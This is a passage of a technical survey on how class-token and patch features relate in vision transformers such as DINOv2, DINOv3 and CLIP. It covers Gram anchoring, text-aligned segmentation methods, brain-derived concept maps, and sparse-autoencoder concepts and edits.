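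### The decay of patch features in DINOv3

Longer training makes the conflict between global and local features clearer. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a successor to DINOv2 with about 7 billion parameters. Over a million training steps, the model's ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its linear-probe segmentation performance on VOC declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Segmentation performance also declined in a model with DINOv2's largest architecture.

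The patches gradually became more similar to the class token. Maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others were smooth at 200,000 steps but had many irrelevant bright patches by 600,000. High-norm patches weren't responsible, because the model had registers and its patch norms stayed stable.

Similarity rises as the segmentation score falls, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. If every patch gained the same multiple of the class token, the ranking of patches in a heatmap would stay the same, apart from the effects of normalization. The bright irrelevant patches are more direct evidence of damage because they show that relations between patches changed.

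The training objective also matters. Marouani and colleagues saw a similar decline in DeiT-III, a transformer trained only on image labels, and attributed it to the lack of a patch-level objective. DINOv3 has such an objective and still declined, so the objective may delay the decline but doesn't prevent it. *DINOv3* suggests that the global objective gradually comes to dominate.

Their remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an early checkpoint as a reference for how patches should relate to one another. Let each row of $X_S$ be a patch vector from the current model, scaled to length one, and let $X_G$ be the same for the early checkpoint. The added loss is

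$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\big\lVert X_S X_S^{\mathsf T}-X_G X_G^{\mathsf T}\big\rVert_F^2$$

Each product is a Gram matrix, a table of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches in the image. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In a stronger version, the early checkpoint processes the image at twice the resolution, and its features are averaged down to the same grid, which makes them smoother.

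| Training | ADE20K mIoU | Depth error (NYU) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 50.3 | 0.307 | 88.2 |
| With the 200,000-step checkpoint | 53.6 | 0.285 | 88.0 |
| The same, at double resolution | 55.7 | 0.281 | 88.0 |

The team added the loss only after a million steps, and dense scores improved markedly within the next 10,000. A checkpoint from 100,000 steps worked equally well at double resolution, but one from a million steps made results worse. Most users won't encounter this problem, because the smaller DINOv3 models are distilled from the finished large one, and the team saw no such decay in them.

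Gram anchoring can restore the grouping of patches, but it doesn't align them with pooled concept directions. Its loss uses only the pairwise similarities between patches and leaves out the class token. Rotating all the patch vectors together preserves these similarities but changes the patches' scores along a fixed direction $w$. In the two-patch example, swapping the coordinates turned an inverted map into a correct one without changing the Gram matrix.

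Even the local benefits of Gram anchoring depend on the setting. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares standard Gram anchoring with a version that uses a DINO checkpoint as the reference. In ViT-B, the DINO reference made corresponding points much easier to match between views but had mixed effects on how well patches preserved the image's appearance. In ViT-L, it helped deep layers preserve appearance but didn't consistently improve matching.

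### What selective pooling leaves unrepaired

Of these changes, only selective pooling has been shown to make text directions work much better on a CLIP-style encoder's final patches. Shi and colleagues also report scores for LazyStrike on the five datasets without a background class:

| Datasets (mIoU) | ViT-B/16: CLIP | ViT-B/16: LazyStrike | ViT-L/14: CLIP | ViT-L/14: LazyStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
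| Pascal VOC | 49.0 | 75.0 | 17.1 | 72.4 |
| Average of the other four | 7.0 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 11.9 |
| Average of all five | 15.4 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 24.0 |

The gap between the two encoder sizes almost disappears, even though LazyStrike keeps the last layer's residual connection, which Lan and colleagues had blamed for the gap. Residual content therefore needn't be harmful. It does harm in ordinary CLIP because training never required the final patches to be in text coordinates, a requirement that pooling over those patches imposes.

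The average of 24.5 is close to the 26.3 that Liu and colleagues got from the value vectors of ordinary CLIP, so retraining seems to make the final patches about as useful as those vectors already were, though the training and test settings differ. ClearCLIP needs no training and still scores much higher, at 37.5, probably because it averages over similar patches. Most of LazyStrike's gain comes from Pascal VOC, where photographs tend to have a few prominent objects. Ranasinghe and colleagues likewise found that CLIPpy did worse in cluttered scenes and with long lists of classes.

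With the class token as the direction, CLIP's pointing accuracy rose from 39.8% to 50.1%, still below the 53.9% of its ResNet version. Half of the maps peak outside the object's box, even though the test uses photographs with a single labelled object, which should be easy.

Registers and separate weights repair DINOv2's patches, and Gram anchoring repairs DINOv3's, but none of these methods ties the patches to the pooled vector. LazyStrike raised the pointing accuracy of the original DINO from 44.5% to 69.7%, so selective pooling can tie patches to the pooled vector without any text. These experiments did not test whether it would do the same for DINOv2, which already trains its patches directly.

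## Text-aligned DINOv2: placing pooled and text directions on its patches

CLIP's training doesn't reach its final patch tokens, which is one reason text directions work badly on them. DINOv2 trains its final patch tokens directly, and they group well by content. But DINOv2 has no text space, and nothing in its training guarantees that a direction learned on the class token means the same thing on a patch.

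### Two losses with separate heads

DINOv2's student network learns to match its teacher's class token and, at hidden positions, its patch tokens. In outline, the sum of the two losses is

$$\mathcal L=H\big(h_t(c_t),\,h_s(c_s)\big)+\sum_{i\in M}H\big(g_t(x_{t,i}),\,g_s(x_{s,i})\big)$$

where $c$ is the final class token, $x_i$ is the final patch token at position $i$, and $M$ is the set of hidden positions. The subscripts $t$ and $s$ stand for teacher and student, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's output matches the teacher's. The functions $h$ and $g$ are small networks called heads. DINOv2 has one head for class tokens and a separate one for patches, and users discard both after training.

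Because the heads are separate, the losses don't tie the two kinds of token to the same coordinates. Suppose we multiplied every final patch token by an invertible matrix $R$ and built $R^{-1}$ into the first step of the patch heads. Both losses would stay the same, but a patch's score along a class-token direction $w$ would change from $w\cdot x_i$ to $w\cdot Rx_i$, which could take any value depending on $R$. In the earlier two-patch example, swapping the coordinates was enough to invert the map.

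The real network is more constrained than this. The same layers produce the class token and the patch tokens, so it can't easily rotate the patches alone, and attention keeps passing content between them. But Marouani and colleagues found that DINOv2's normalization layers push the class token and the patches apart. We therefore need an experiment to find out how well class-token directions work on the patches.

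### Joining the class token and the averaged patches

The simplest way to connect DINOv2 to text is locked-image tuning (LiT), which freezes the image encoder and trains a text encoder to match its output. LiT normally uses only the class token, but *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni et al., 2024) extends it to patches with a method called dino.txt.

They freeze DINOv2's ViT-L/14, add two trainable transformer layers on top, and train a text encoder from scratch with CLIP's contrastive objective. To represent an image, they take the class token $c'$ and the patch tokens $f_i'$ that leave the added layers, average the patch tokens, and join the average to the class token end to end. The text embedding has the same double length, so it also has two halves, $t_1$ and $t_2$. Apart from normalization, the score for a caption is

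$$g\cdot t=c'\cdot t_1+\frac1N\sum_i f_i'\cdot t_2$$

For classification, dino.txt uses the whole score. For segmentation, it drops $t_1$ and compares each patch with $t_2$ by cosine similarity.

The second term follows the averaging identity used in class activation maps. The patch scores $f_i'\cdot t_2$ add up exactly to the patch half of the image's score, although the cosine then divides each score by the length of its patch vector. The class-token half has no patch map, so the heatmap covers only part of what the model uses to match an image with a caption.

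An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the dog's patches score highest, but freezing DINOv2 makes this more likely. Take a photo in which a dog covers a share $s$ of the patches and lawn covers the rest, and another photo with only lawn. If the average dog patch is $m_d$ and the average lawn patch is $m_l$ in both photos, the difference between the two photos' patch scores is

$$s\,\big(m_d\cdot t_2-m_l\cdot t_2\big)$$

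The patch half can score the dog photo higher for "dog" only if $t_2$ scores dog patches above lawn patches. This argument fails if attention has copied information about the dog into the lawn patches, because those patches then differ between the photos. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained their whole network with average pooling, so it could learn such copying, and it segmented poorly. In dino.txt, training can change only the two added layers. The argument also fails if nearly every dog in the training data stands on a lawn, because few photos then separate the two.

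### Segmentation with and without the averaged half

Jose and colleagues compared several image representations before adding the extra layers. Retrieval here means the share of COCO captions for which the model ranks the right image first.

| Image vector matched with text | ImageNet accuracy | COCO retrieval | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 78.8 | 30.2 | 8.3 |
| Average patch | 74.7 | 32.7 | 13.3 |
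| Maximum over patches | 70.2 | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Class token and maximum | 78.2 | 31.9 | 16.8 |
| Class token and average | 79.2 | 34.7 | 18.2 |

The rise in segmentation from 8.3 to 18.2 may not come only from adding the averaged half, because the scoring method also changes. The first row scores value vectors, as MaskCLIP does, whereas the other rows score the final patch tokens. This choice matters a lot in the finished dino.txt model, where value vectors score 7.0 on ADE20K and final patch tokens score 20.6. We can't use that gap to estimate what the class-token version would have scored on final patch tokens, because the finished model's text encoder learned to match those tokens.

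Comparing the last row with average pooling alone is fairer, and the result is surprising. Adding a class token that segmentation doesn't use raises mIoU from 13.3 to 18.2. The class token may account for the parts of a caption that describe the whole scene, leaving more of $t_2$ for local content. Jose and colleagues don't test this, and with maximum pooling, adding the class token lowers the score slightly.

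The two added layers help retrieval more than segmentation. With a larger batch size, they raised retrieval from 35.1 to 42.1 and segmentation on ADE20K from 18.2 to 20.4. Jose and colleagues suggest that the layers let the frozen features adapt to captioned web images, which differ from the images DINOv2 was trained on.

Joining the class token to every patch at test time makes segmentation worse, lowering mIoU on Cityscapes from 32.1 to 26.2. The class token mostly describes the most prominent thing in the image, and the term $c'\cdot t_1$ is the same at every patch, so it favors the prominent class everywhere. The shared channels in CLIP's residual content favor some classes in a similar way.

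Many of the remaining errors come from giving regions the wrong names rather than outlining them badly. Jose and colleagues also tried a slower procedure that processes about 800 crops of each image and groups the resulting features into 32 clusters, which raised the ADE20K score to 25.1. Replacing the clusters with the true outlines raised it only to 38.9. In one bathroom photo, the model labelled a wall "shower", which suggests that the patch features also contain information about their surroundings.

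Some of the naming errors come from the text directions. Jose and colleagues averaged the patch features inside the true outlines of each ADE20K class and looked for the word with the closest embedding. The closest word was "facade" for "building" and "people" for "person". Using these words as the class names raised mIoU by 2.1 points without any change to the patches.

The same alignment method is available for DINOv3. *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds a segmentation system on that version and adds modules that refine the comparison between patches and text.

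### Mapping CLIP's text directions onto DINOv2

Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, use CLIP's existing text encoder instead of training a new one. Their method, Talk2DINO, freezes both CLIP and DINOv2 and learns only a small function that turns a CLIP text embedding $t$ into a direction among DINOv2's patch tokens:

$$\psi(t)=W_b^{\mathsf T}\tanh\big(W_a^{\mathsf T}t+b_a\big)+b_b$$

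The matrices $W_a$ and $W_b$ and the vectors $b_a$ and $b_b$ are the only things it trains, using about 80,000 captioned images from COCO.

A caption doesn't specify which patches it describes, so Talk2DINO uses DINOv2's attention to choose them. In the last layer of the base model, the class token has twelve attention heads, which tend to highlight different parts of an image. For each head $h$, Talk2DINO averages the final patch tokens with that head's attention as weights. It then keeps the head whose average best matches the caption:

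$$v^{(h)}=\sum_i a_i^{(h)}x_i,\qquad \text{score}=\max_h\cos\big(v^{(h)},\psi(t)\big)$$

Training raises this score for matching captions and lowers it for mismatched ones. A caption about a dog can therefore shape $\psi$ mainly through the head that attends to the dog. At test time, the basic version compares every patch directly with $\psi(t)$, without using the attention maps.

Talk2DINO takes an attention-weighted average of the final patch tokens themselves, whereas CLIP's class token collects an attention-weighted average of transformed values $Vx_i$. Talk2DINO's pooled score before normalization is therefore a weighted average of the patch scores, and a direction that works for the pooled vector is already in the same coordinates as the patches.

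The results for ViT-L/14, all mIoU, are:

| Dataset | NACLIP (CLIP) | dino.txt (DINOv2) | Talk2DINO (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 78.7 | 62.1 | 87.1 |
| Pascal Context | 32.1 | 30.9 | 39.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | 21.4 | 20.9 | 27.0 |
| Cityscapes | 31.4 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| ADE20K | 17.3 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Average | 36.2 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

On average, dino.txt, which trains DINOv2 with text, scores below NACLIP, a repair of CLIP that needs no training, mainly because of its lower score on Pascal VOC. Jose and colleagues attribute the VOC result to the dataset's many close-ups of a single centred object, which differ from dino.txt's training data.

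Talk2DINO's lead over dino.txt is also hard to attribute to the method alone. Talk2DINO was trained on COCO's carefully written captions, while dino.txt's were collected from the web. More than half of the gap comes from Pascal VOC. ProxyCLIP, which combines CLIP with DINO, averages 41.8, almost the same as Talk2DINO.

For datasets with a "background" label, Talk2DINO also mixes some of DINOv2's attention into each class's map. This raised the score on COCO's object classes from 37.1 to 41.0. The resulting map partly reflects DINOv2's attention, so it is less suitable as a map of the concept alone.

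### A direct test of class-token directions

One of Barsellotti and colleagues' ablations comes close to answering the question that DINOv2's losses leave open. They trained the text map on different image vectors and always tested it on patches. The averages over the same five datasets, for DINOv2's base model, are:

| Image vector used in training | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Class token | 35.6 |
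| Patches weighted by the average attention of all heads | 41.1 |
| Average of the heads' vectors, weighted by their match with the caption | 38.5 |
| One head's vector, drawn at random with better matches more likely | 37.7 |
| Best-matching head's vector | 42.5 |

The text map in the first row is never trained on patch tokens, yet its directions score 35.6 on patches, compared with 12.6 for the raw map of CLIP's ViT-B/16. So DINOv2's class token and final patches must share much of their coordinate system, even though separate heads don't require it. Sharing layers and exchanging content through attention may be enough to produce this agreement.

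The agreement is weaker in cluttered scenes. On Pascal VOC, the class-token version scores 84.5, 2.6 points below the full method. On Cityscapes, it scores 22.6, compared with 36.6 for the full method. The class token for a street scene combines information about cars, road, buildings and sky, which makes it harder to learn a separate direction for each.

Segmentation scores like these can be high even when individual heatmaps peak in the wrong place. Barsellotti and colleagues don't report pointing accuracy or score contrast for the class-token version, so we don't know whether its individual heatmaps are equally good.

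In this ablation, Talk2DINO's class-token version scores 17.2 on ADE20K with final patch tokens, compared with 8.3 for dino.txt's class-token version with value vectors. The two experiments also use different text encoders, training data and model sizes, but the gap suggests that reading value vectors caused much of dino.txt's low score. If so, the averaged half of dino.txt contributes less than the rise from 8.3 to 18.2 implies.

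The shape of the text map matters little. A linear map averages 41.1, against 42.5 for the version with the tanh function, so CLIP's text directions and DINOv2's patch directions are already arranged in similar ways. The choice of image encoder matters far more. For several encoders of base size, Barsellotti and colleagues also trained a linear probe to name single patches in Pascal VOC:

| Image encoder | Patch probe accuracy | Talk2DINO, average mIoU |
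|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| DINO | 0.73 | 12.9 |
| CLIP | 0.89 | 18.5 |
| DINOv2 without registers | 0.96 | 34.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.97 | 42.5 |

CLIP's patches contain enough information for a probe to name 89% of them correctly, yet the text map scores only 18.5 on them. The probe learns from labelled patches, while the text map learns from averages chosen by attention. Barsellotti and colleagues think the text map does poorly partly because CLIP's attention maps are noisy.

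Noisy attention also explains why registers help DINOv2 here. Without them, a few high-norm patches receive much of the class token's attention and dominate the averages. In the large model, registers raised the average score from 23.5 to 42.0. In the small model, whose attention maps have no such patches, the version without registers did slightly better.

### Directions learned from brain responses

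Concept directions can come from human brain activity instead of text. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (Luo, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) uses functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel, the paper fits a linear model that predicts the voxel's response from an image's pooled embedding, scaled to length one. The model's weights form a direction in the pooled space, which the paper then applies to patches to see which part of the image the voxel responds to.

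The data come from four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs three times. Each person saw about 9,000 photographs that no one else saw, and the models were trained on these. All four saw the remaining 1,000 or so, which were the test set.

Luo and colleagues use three frozen encoders and adapt their patches in two ways:

| Encoder | Patch vectors | Shifted or mirrored copies averaged |
|---|---|---|
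| CLIP ViT-B/16 | NACLIP | 51 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers | MaskCLIP's value vectors | 25 |
| SigLIP, through NVIDIA's RADIOv2.5 | MaskCLIP's value vectors | 25 |

RADIOv2.5 was trained to imitate several encoders at once, and an adapter converts its features into SigLIP's space. Luo and colleagues used value vectors for the two encoders with registers because nobody had studied self-correlation attention in such models.

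One way to reduce noise is to compute patch vectors for shifted or mirrored copies of the image, move the vectors back to their original positions and average them. Noise that changes position relative to the objects partly cancels out. But if every copy of a dog photo produces an inverted map, the average will be inverted too. With NACLIP, averaging raised mIoU by 0.5 to 2 points on four segmentation datasets.

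Value vectors are a reasonable choice for a direction learned on the class token, because the class token aggregates them, but results from dino.txt and Talk2DINO suggest that DINOv2's final patch tokens may work better. Luo and colleagues justify adapting the patches on the grounds that contrastive models are supervised only on the class token. This applies to CLIP but not to DINOv2, whose training also supervises the patch tokens.

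Their main quantitative check of the brain maps uses only CLIP. For each brain region known to prefer faces, places, bodies, words or food, they took the 100 test images that produced the strongest response. They compared the region's heatmap with CLIP text heatmaps for the five categories and recorded which text heatmap correlated best. Choosing at random would match the region's preferred category 20% of the time.

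| Region's preferred category | Images whose best match was that category (range over four people) |
|---|---|
| Places | 75–89% |
| Food | 48–73% |
| Bodies | 41–55% |
| Faces | 40–54% |
| Words | 23–38% |

In three of the four people, the heatmaps for the word region matched another category more often than words. The other regions did better, but the brain and text heatmaps both come from the same CLIP patch vectors, so they share the same errors. A high correlation shows that the brain direction and the text direction behave alike on these patches, not that either map highlights the right place. Hand-drawn outlines would provide an independent check.

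The evidence for DINOv2 consists of example images and comparisons with the other encoders' maps. DINOv2's heatmap for the food region left out the toppings on a pizza, and its maps for the face region depended less on eyes, noses and mouths. CLIP's and SigLIP's maps were more similar to each other than to DINOv2's. Luo and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 relies more on colour and texture than on meaning because it learned without language.

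Value vectors alone can't explain this difference, because the SigLIP maps use them too. But they might suit DINOv2 less well than SigLIP, and the study doesn't repeat the DINOv2 maps with final patch tokens. The toppings could therefore be missing because of DINOv2's features, the fitted direction or the choice of patch vectors.

Some errors clearly come from the direction, so even a perfect patch encoder would still make them. With CLIP, the food region's map highlighted sunglasses in one image and a pink dress in another. Luo and colleagues note that food in the photographs is often small and brightly coloured, so a model that predicts the response to food can also learn these properties.

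### Localization through a language model

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference between CLIP and DINOv2. The study connected frozen image encoders to a frozen language model through a trained linear projector, which turns each patch token into an input for the language model. The concepts come from sparse autoencoders trained on the language model's text activations, and they already have written descriptions.

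The projector was trained on captions and questions about images, with an extra penalty when the text autoencoders reconstructed the projected patches poorly. This penalty encourages the projector to represent patches with the same features as words.

To test localization, they took the three most active concepts in each layer of the language model for 380 COCO images. Another language model discarded concepts that didn't describe a recognizable object in the image. The score is the share of the remaining concepts whose most active patch lies inside the object's box:

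| Language model | CLIP | I-JEPA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 0.717 | 0.918 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.261 | 0.770 | 0.913 |

I-JEPA is a self-supervised encoder that learns to predict the features of hidden image regions. Kravets and colleagues highlight the first row and attribute CLIP's low score to its global training objective, which they think makes the patches lose local detail.

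The other rows weaken that explanation. With Gemma-2-9B, the score for the same frozen CLIP encoder more than triples. The language model can't recover information that CLIP lost, so CLIP's patches must contain enough to locate at least 64% of the selected objects. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since LLaMA-3.1-8B is nearly as large and reaches only 0.261. The score measures the whole chain of encoder, projector, language model and autoencoder.

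The trained projector can also correct a mismatch between patch and text coordinates, which a pooled direction can't do. After the projector, the language model's attention mixes the patches again before they reach the autoencoders. DINOv2's high scores show that this chain can reliably use the local content in DINOv2's patches, but not that a direction learned on its class token would peak in the right place.

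Each of the three encoders activates different concepts, so they aren't necessarily tested on the same objects. The study also doesn't report how often a random patch would fall inside the boxes, so CLIP's 0.201 may be close to chance. Kravets and colleagues found that the strongest activations across layers came from an average of about five different patches per image in CLIP and about nine in DINOv2. A few dominant patches could therefore account for many of CLIP's misses, though the study doesn't test whether these are high-norm patches.

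Editing the patches gives stronger evidence that the encoders differ. Kravets and colleagues subtracted a concept's direction from the patches inside an object's box, or added the direction of another object, and asked the language model to describe the image. They scored each result 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description invented other details, and 2 if it worked cleanly. With Gemma-2-2B, DINOv2 averaged 1.43 for removing objects and 1.46 for replacing them, while CLIP averaged 0.40 and 0.18.

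CLIP remained far behind with Gemma-2-9B, at 0.36 and 0.62, even though its localization score was much higher there. If CLIP's patches outside the box also carry information about the object, editing only those inside would leave much of that information in place. DINOv2's success also depends on the trained link, since its averages with Gemma-2-2B fell to 0.22 and 0.06 without the autoencoder penalty.

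## Sparse features in DINO: concepts that fire away from their object

A sparse autoencoder trained on an encoder's class tokens finds concepts that describe whole images, while one trained on patch tokens finds concepts that describe small squares of an image. Some patch concepts in DINO models activate everywhere except on the object they depend on, even though patch concepts should be easier to locate.

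### Class-token and patch dictionaries

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder computes activations $z_k$ for a vector $x$ and uses them to rebuild an approximation $\hat x$:

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}(Ex+e),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

TopK keeps the few largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the feature directions $d_k$, the matrix $E$ and the offsets $e$ and $b$ to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible.

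A class-token dictionary trains on only one vector per image. If nearly every cow in the training images stands in a field, one feature for "cow in a field" reconstructs the class tokens about as well as separate features for cows and fields, and it uses only one of the few activations allowed. A patch dictionary trains on cow patches and field patches separately, so it is more likely to learn a separate feature for each.

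Running a class-token dictionary on every patch token may not produce a reliable heatmap, even though both kinds of token have the same number of coordinates. A feature like "cow in a field" may not match any single patch. The same coordinates may also represent different things in the two kinds of token, because DINOv2 trains them through separate heads and its normalization layers push them apart.

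The offsets can make a feature active on every patch or on none, a problem that a plain direction doesn't have. Suppose a "dog" feature is active when a vector scores above 0.5 along its direction. Class tokens score 0.9 for images with a dog and 0.1 for other images, so the threshold separates them. If dog patches score 1.5 and lawn patches 0.7, the feature is active on the whole image. If every patch scores 1.2 lower, the feature is active nowhere. A plain direction would rank the dog's patches first in both cases.

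These are reasons to expect errors, not measurements of them. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid the problem by training separate dictionaries for DINOv3's large model:

| | Class-token dictionary | Patch dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last | Second-last |
| Vectors per image | 1 | 256 |
| Number of features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Vectors processed in training | 2 million | 25 to 100 million |

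Since the dictionaries come from different layers, connecting a class-token feature to the patches requires the part of the network that lies between them.

### Which concepts a classifier uses

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a single dictionary on all the tokens of DINOv2's base model with registers. Each image has 261 tokens: 256 patches, four registers and the class token. The dictionary has 32,000 features, of which about eight are active per token, and it explains more than 88% of the variance in tokens from ImageNet. Each feature's direction has to be a weighted average of typical token vectors, which makes the features more consistent from one training run to the next.

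To find out which features matter for classification, Fel and colleagues use a linear classifier. If $w_c$ is its weight vector for class $c$, a token's score splits into one term per active feature:

$$w_c\cdot x\approx w_c\cdot b+\sum_k z_k\,(d_k\cdot w_c)$$

Averaging a feature's term over tokens and images gives its importance for the class:

$$I_{k,c}=\mathbb E[z_k]\,(d_k\cdot w_c)$$

A feature is therefore important if it is active often or strongly and its direction agrees with the class's weights. (The paper's appendix describes the classifier's input as the average patch joined to the class token. In that case each half has its own weights, and the formula applies to each half separately.)

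Segmentation relies on different features. When Fel and colleagues fitted linear models for this task, the 50 most important features all followed the edges of objects. A heatmap of one of these features would highlight an object's outline but not its interior, even though the feature helps locate the object.

### "Elsewhere" concepts

The most important features for classification included object parts and what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. In a picture of a rabbit, such a feature is active across most of the surroundings and inactive on the rabbit. According to the paper, this activation disappears when the rabbit is removed, which suggests that the feature doesn't simply detect background.

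The evidence comes from comparing two maps. An activation map shows where the feature is active. A masking map shows which parts of the image the activation depends on. Fel and colleagues made masking maps with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the feature's activation each time. The score of location $i$ is the average activation over the masks that leave it visible:

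$$\Gamma_i=\mathbb E\big[f(x\odot m)\,\big|\,m_i=1\big]$$

where $m$ is the mask, $x\odot m$ is the masked image, and $f$ is the encoder followed by the autoencoder. Each map took 8,000 runs of the network.

A made-up example shows why both maps are needed. Suppose a picture consists of a rabbit and a lawn, and each is independently visible in half of the runs.

| | "Elsewhere" feature | Ordinary lawn feature |
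|---|---|---|
| Activation with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Activation with only the rabbit visible | 0.9 | 0 |
| Activation with only the lawn visible | 0.1 | 1 |
| Activation with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Masking score of the rabbit | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Masking score of the lawn | 0.55 | 1 |

Both features could have the same activation map on the full picture, with a bright lawn and a dark rabbit. Only the masking map shows that one of them depends on the rabbit. In the published examples, the activation maps highlight the surroundings and the masking maps highlight the animal.

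It is harder to tell how common these features are. Fel and colleagues write that "Elsewhere" concepts are typically among the most important features for a wide range of ImageNet classes. But they show masking maps for only three classes (rabbit, fox and cat), and their appendix doesn't report how many classes they checked, how many features met their description, or how well the masking maps overlapped with the animals on average. The examples establish that such features exist in DINOv2 but not that they are common. Also, even if a masking map shows that the animal is the region that matters most, the activation may not drop to zero when the animal is removed.

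Fel and colleagues interpret the features as a kind of spatial logic, "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that spreading evidence about a class over many patches makes recognition more robust, for example when something partly hides the object, and suits a classifier that averages the patches. But DINOv2 was already frozen when that classifier was trained, so the classifier can't explain why DINOv2 developed these features.

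The autoencoder's sparsity offers a simpler explanation for the dark region on the object. Suppose every patch token contains some information that the image shows a rabbit. On a lawn patch, which has little else to encode, a feature for that information is easily among the eight or so active ones. On the rabbit itself, features for fur, ears and eyes may take its place. The activation map would then be dark on the rabbit, even though the information is present there too. Comparing the raw patch tokens with the feature's direction, without the TopK step, would help decide between these explanations.

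In either case, patches outside the object contain information about it. This fits an earlier result from Darcet and colleagues, who could often recognize an image's ImageNet class from a single ordinary DINOv2 patch, although some of the patches they used must have been on the object.

An important "Elsewhere" feature doesn't necessarily make the heatmap for the whole class wrong. Suppose three of an image's ten patches show a dog. A "fur" feature activates at 2 on those three patches, an "Elsewhere" feature activates at 1 on the other seven, and both directions align equally well with the classifier's weights for "dog".

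| | "Fur" | "Elsewhere" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation where active | 2 | 1 |
| Number of patches | 3 | 7 |
| Average over all ten patches | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The "Elsewhere" feature is more important because it covers more of the image. But each dog patch scores 2 for the class and each lawn patch scores 1, so the class heatmap is correct. The heatmap would be inverted if the "Elsewhere" feature's activation were above 2. We can't tell which case applies from the importance ranking, because it averages over patches.

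People tend to misread a single feature's heatmap because they assume the feature is about whatever is in the bright patches. The rabbit feature depends on the rabbit but fires on the grass around it, so someone who saw only the activation map would conclude that the classifier recognizes rabbits by the grass.

### Concepts found on only one kind of token

The dictionary covers every kind of token, so Fel and colleagues could also check which kinds each feature activates on. They averaged each feature's activation at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. Most features could appear almost anywhere, but some appeared at only a few positions. Three features were active throughout the dataset and only indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. On a landscape photograph, the map of the "bottom" feature might easily be mistaken for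 a map of grass.

Only one feature was exclusive to the class token. It was active in every image, so it carries no information about what an image shows. Fel and colleagues link it to the positional embedding, a learned vector that the network adds to each input token to mark its position.

Hundreds of features fired only on the registers. The examples respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style, or wide-angle lens distortion. These properties have no location, so a patch heatmap is unsuited to these features. However, Varma and colleagues trained autoencoders on the registers of a smaller DINOv2 model and found mostly high-level concepts, so it is not settled what registers typically contain.

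The dictionary describes most of the class token with features that also occur on other tokens, but this doesn't show that the class token holds almost nothing of its own. The overlap is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply class-token directions to patches, and it agrees with the ablation in Talk2DINO, where text directions trained on class tokens segmented patches fairly well.

The training data may exaggerate the overlap, though. Only one in 261 training vectors was a class token, so the autoencoder could reduce its loss only slightly by reserving features to reconstruct class tokens better. This can't be the whole explanation, since registers were only four times as common and still got hundreds of features. The 88% figure covers all tokens together, so it doesn't measure how well the dictionary represents class tokens.

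### From a class-token feature to an edited image

Gu and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with a feature of the class token and looking for the patch features that support it. Their method, RecSAEI ("reconstructive SAE intervention"), then changes those patch features and turns the result into an image, so people can see what the class-token feature stands for. A separately trained decoder produces the image from DINOv3's patch tokens. It does not accept the class token, so every edit has to go through the patches.

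Let $y_c$ be the activation of class-token feature $c$ in the last layer, and $h_p$ the token of patch $p$ in the second-last layer. The method first computes the gradient

$$g_p=\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_p}$$

which is the direction in which a small change to the patch would raise the feature fastest. It keeps the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the total gradient length and leaves the other patches unchanged.

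The next step compares the gradient with the patch dictionary. If $d_k$ is the direction of patch feature $k$ and $z_{p,k}$ its activation on patch $p$, the sensitivity $q_{p,k}$ and the overall score $\sigma_k$ are

$$q_{p,k}=g_p\cdot d_k,\qquad \sigma_k=\sum_p\big|z_{p,k}\,q_{p,k}\big|$$

The sensitivity measures how much the class-token feature would rise if the patch moved a short distance along $d_k$. Multiplying by the activation favors patch features that are actually present in the image. In this made-up example with one patch, the method keeps two features:

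| Patch feature | Activation | Sensitivity | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown neck | 10 | −0.1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Black spots | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Red crest | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No |

The class-token feature is most sensitive to a red crest, but this bird doesn't have one. When Gu and colleagues selected 128 features by sensitivity alone, 96.0% of them were inactive on all the chosen patches, and the edits became less selective.

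The method then adds up the directions of the $K$ selected features, weighted by their sensitivities:

$$v_p=\sum_{k\in S_K}q_{p,k}\,d_k,\qquad h_p'=h_p+s\,\lVert H\rVert\,\frac{v_p}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $S_K$ is the set of selected features, $\lVert H\rVert$ and $\lVert v\rVert$ are the overall lengths of the patch tokens and of the combined edit, and $s$ is the strength. A positive $s$ should raise the class-token feature and a negative $s$ should lower it. The edited patches then pass through the last layer and the decoder, which produces an image. In the example, a positive edit makes the neck less brown and adds black spots.

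The made-up example is based on one of the paper's pictures, in which raising a class-token feature gradually turned a bird's brown neck grey with black spots. The same edit to a feature learned on photographs of cars made the headlights taller and brighter.

### How reliably the edits work

To check an edit, Gu and colleagues fed the new image back into DINOv3 and measured whether the class-token feature had changed. Part of the answer follows from the method's design. For a small edit, the change in $y_c$ is proportional to

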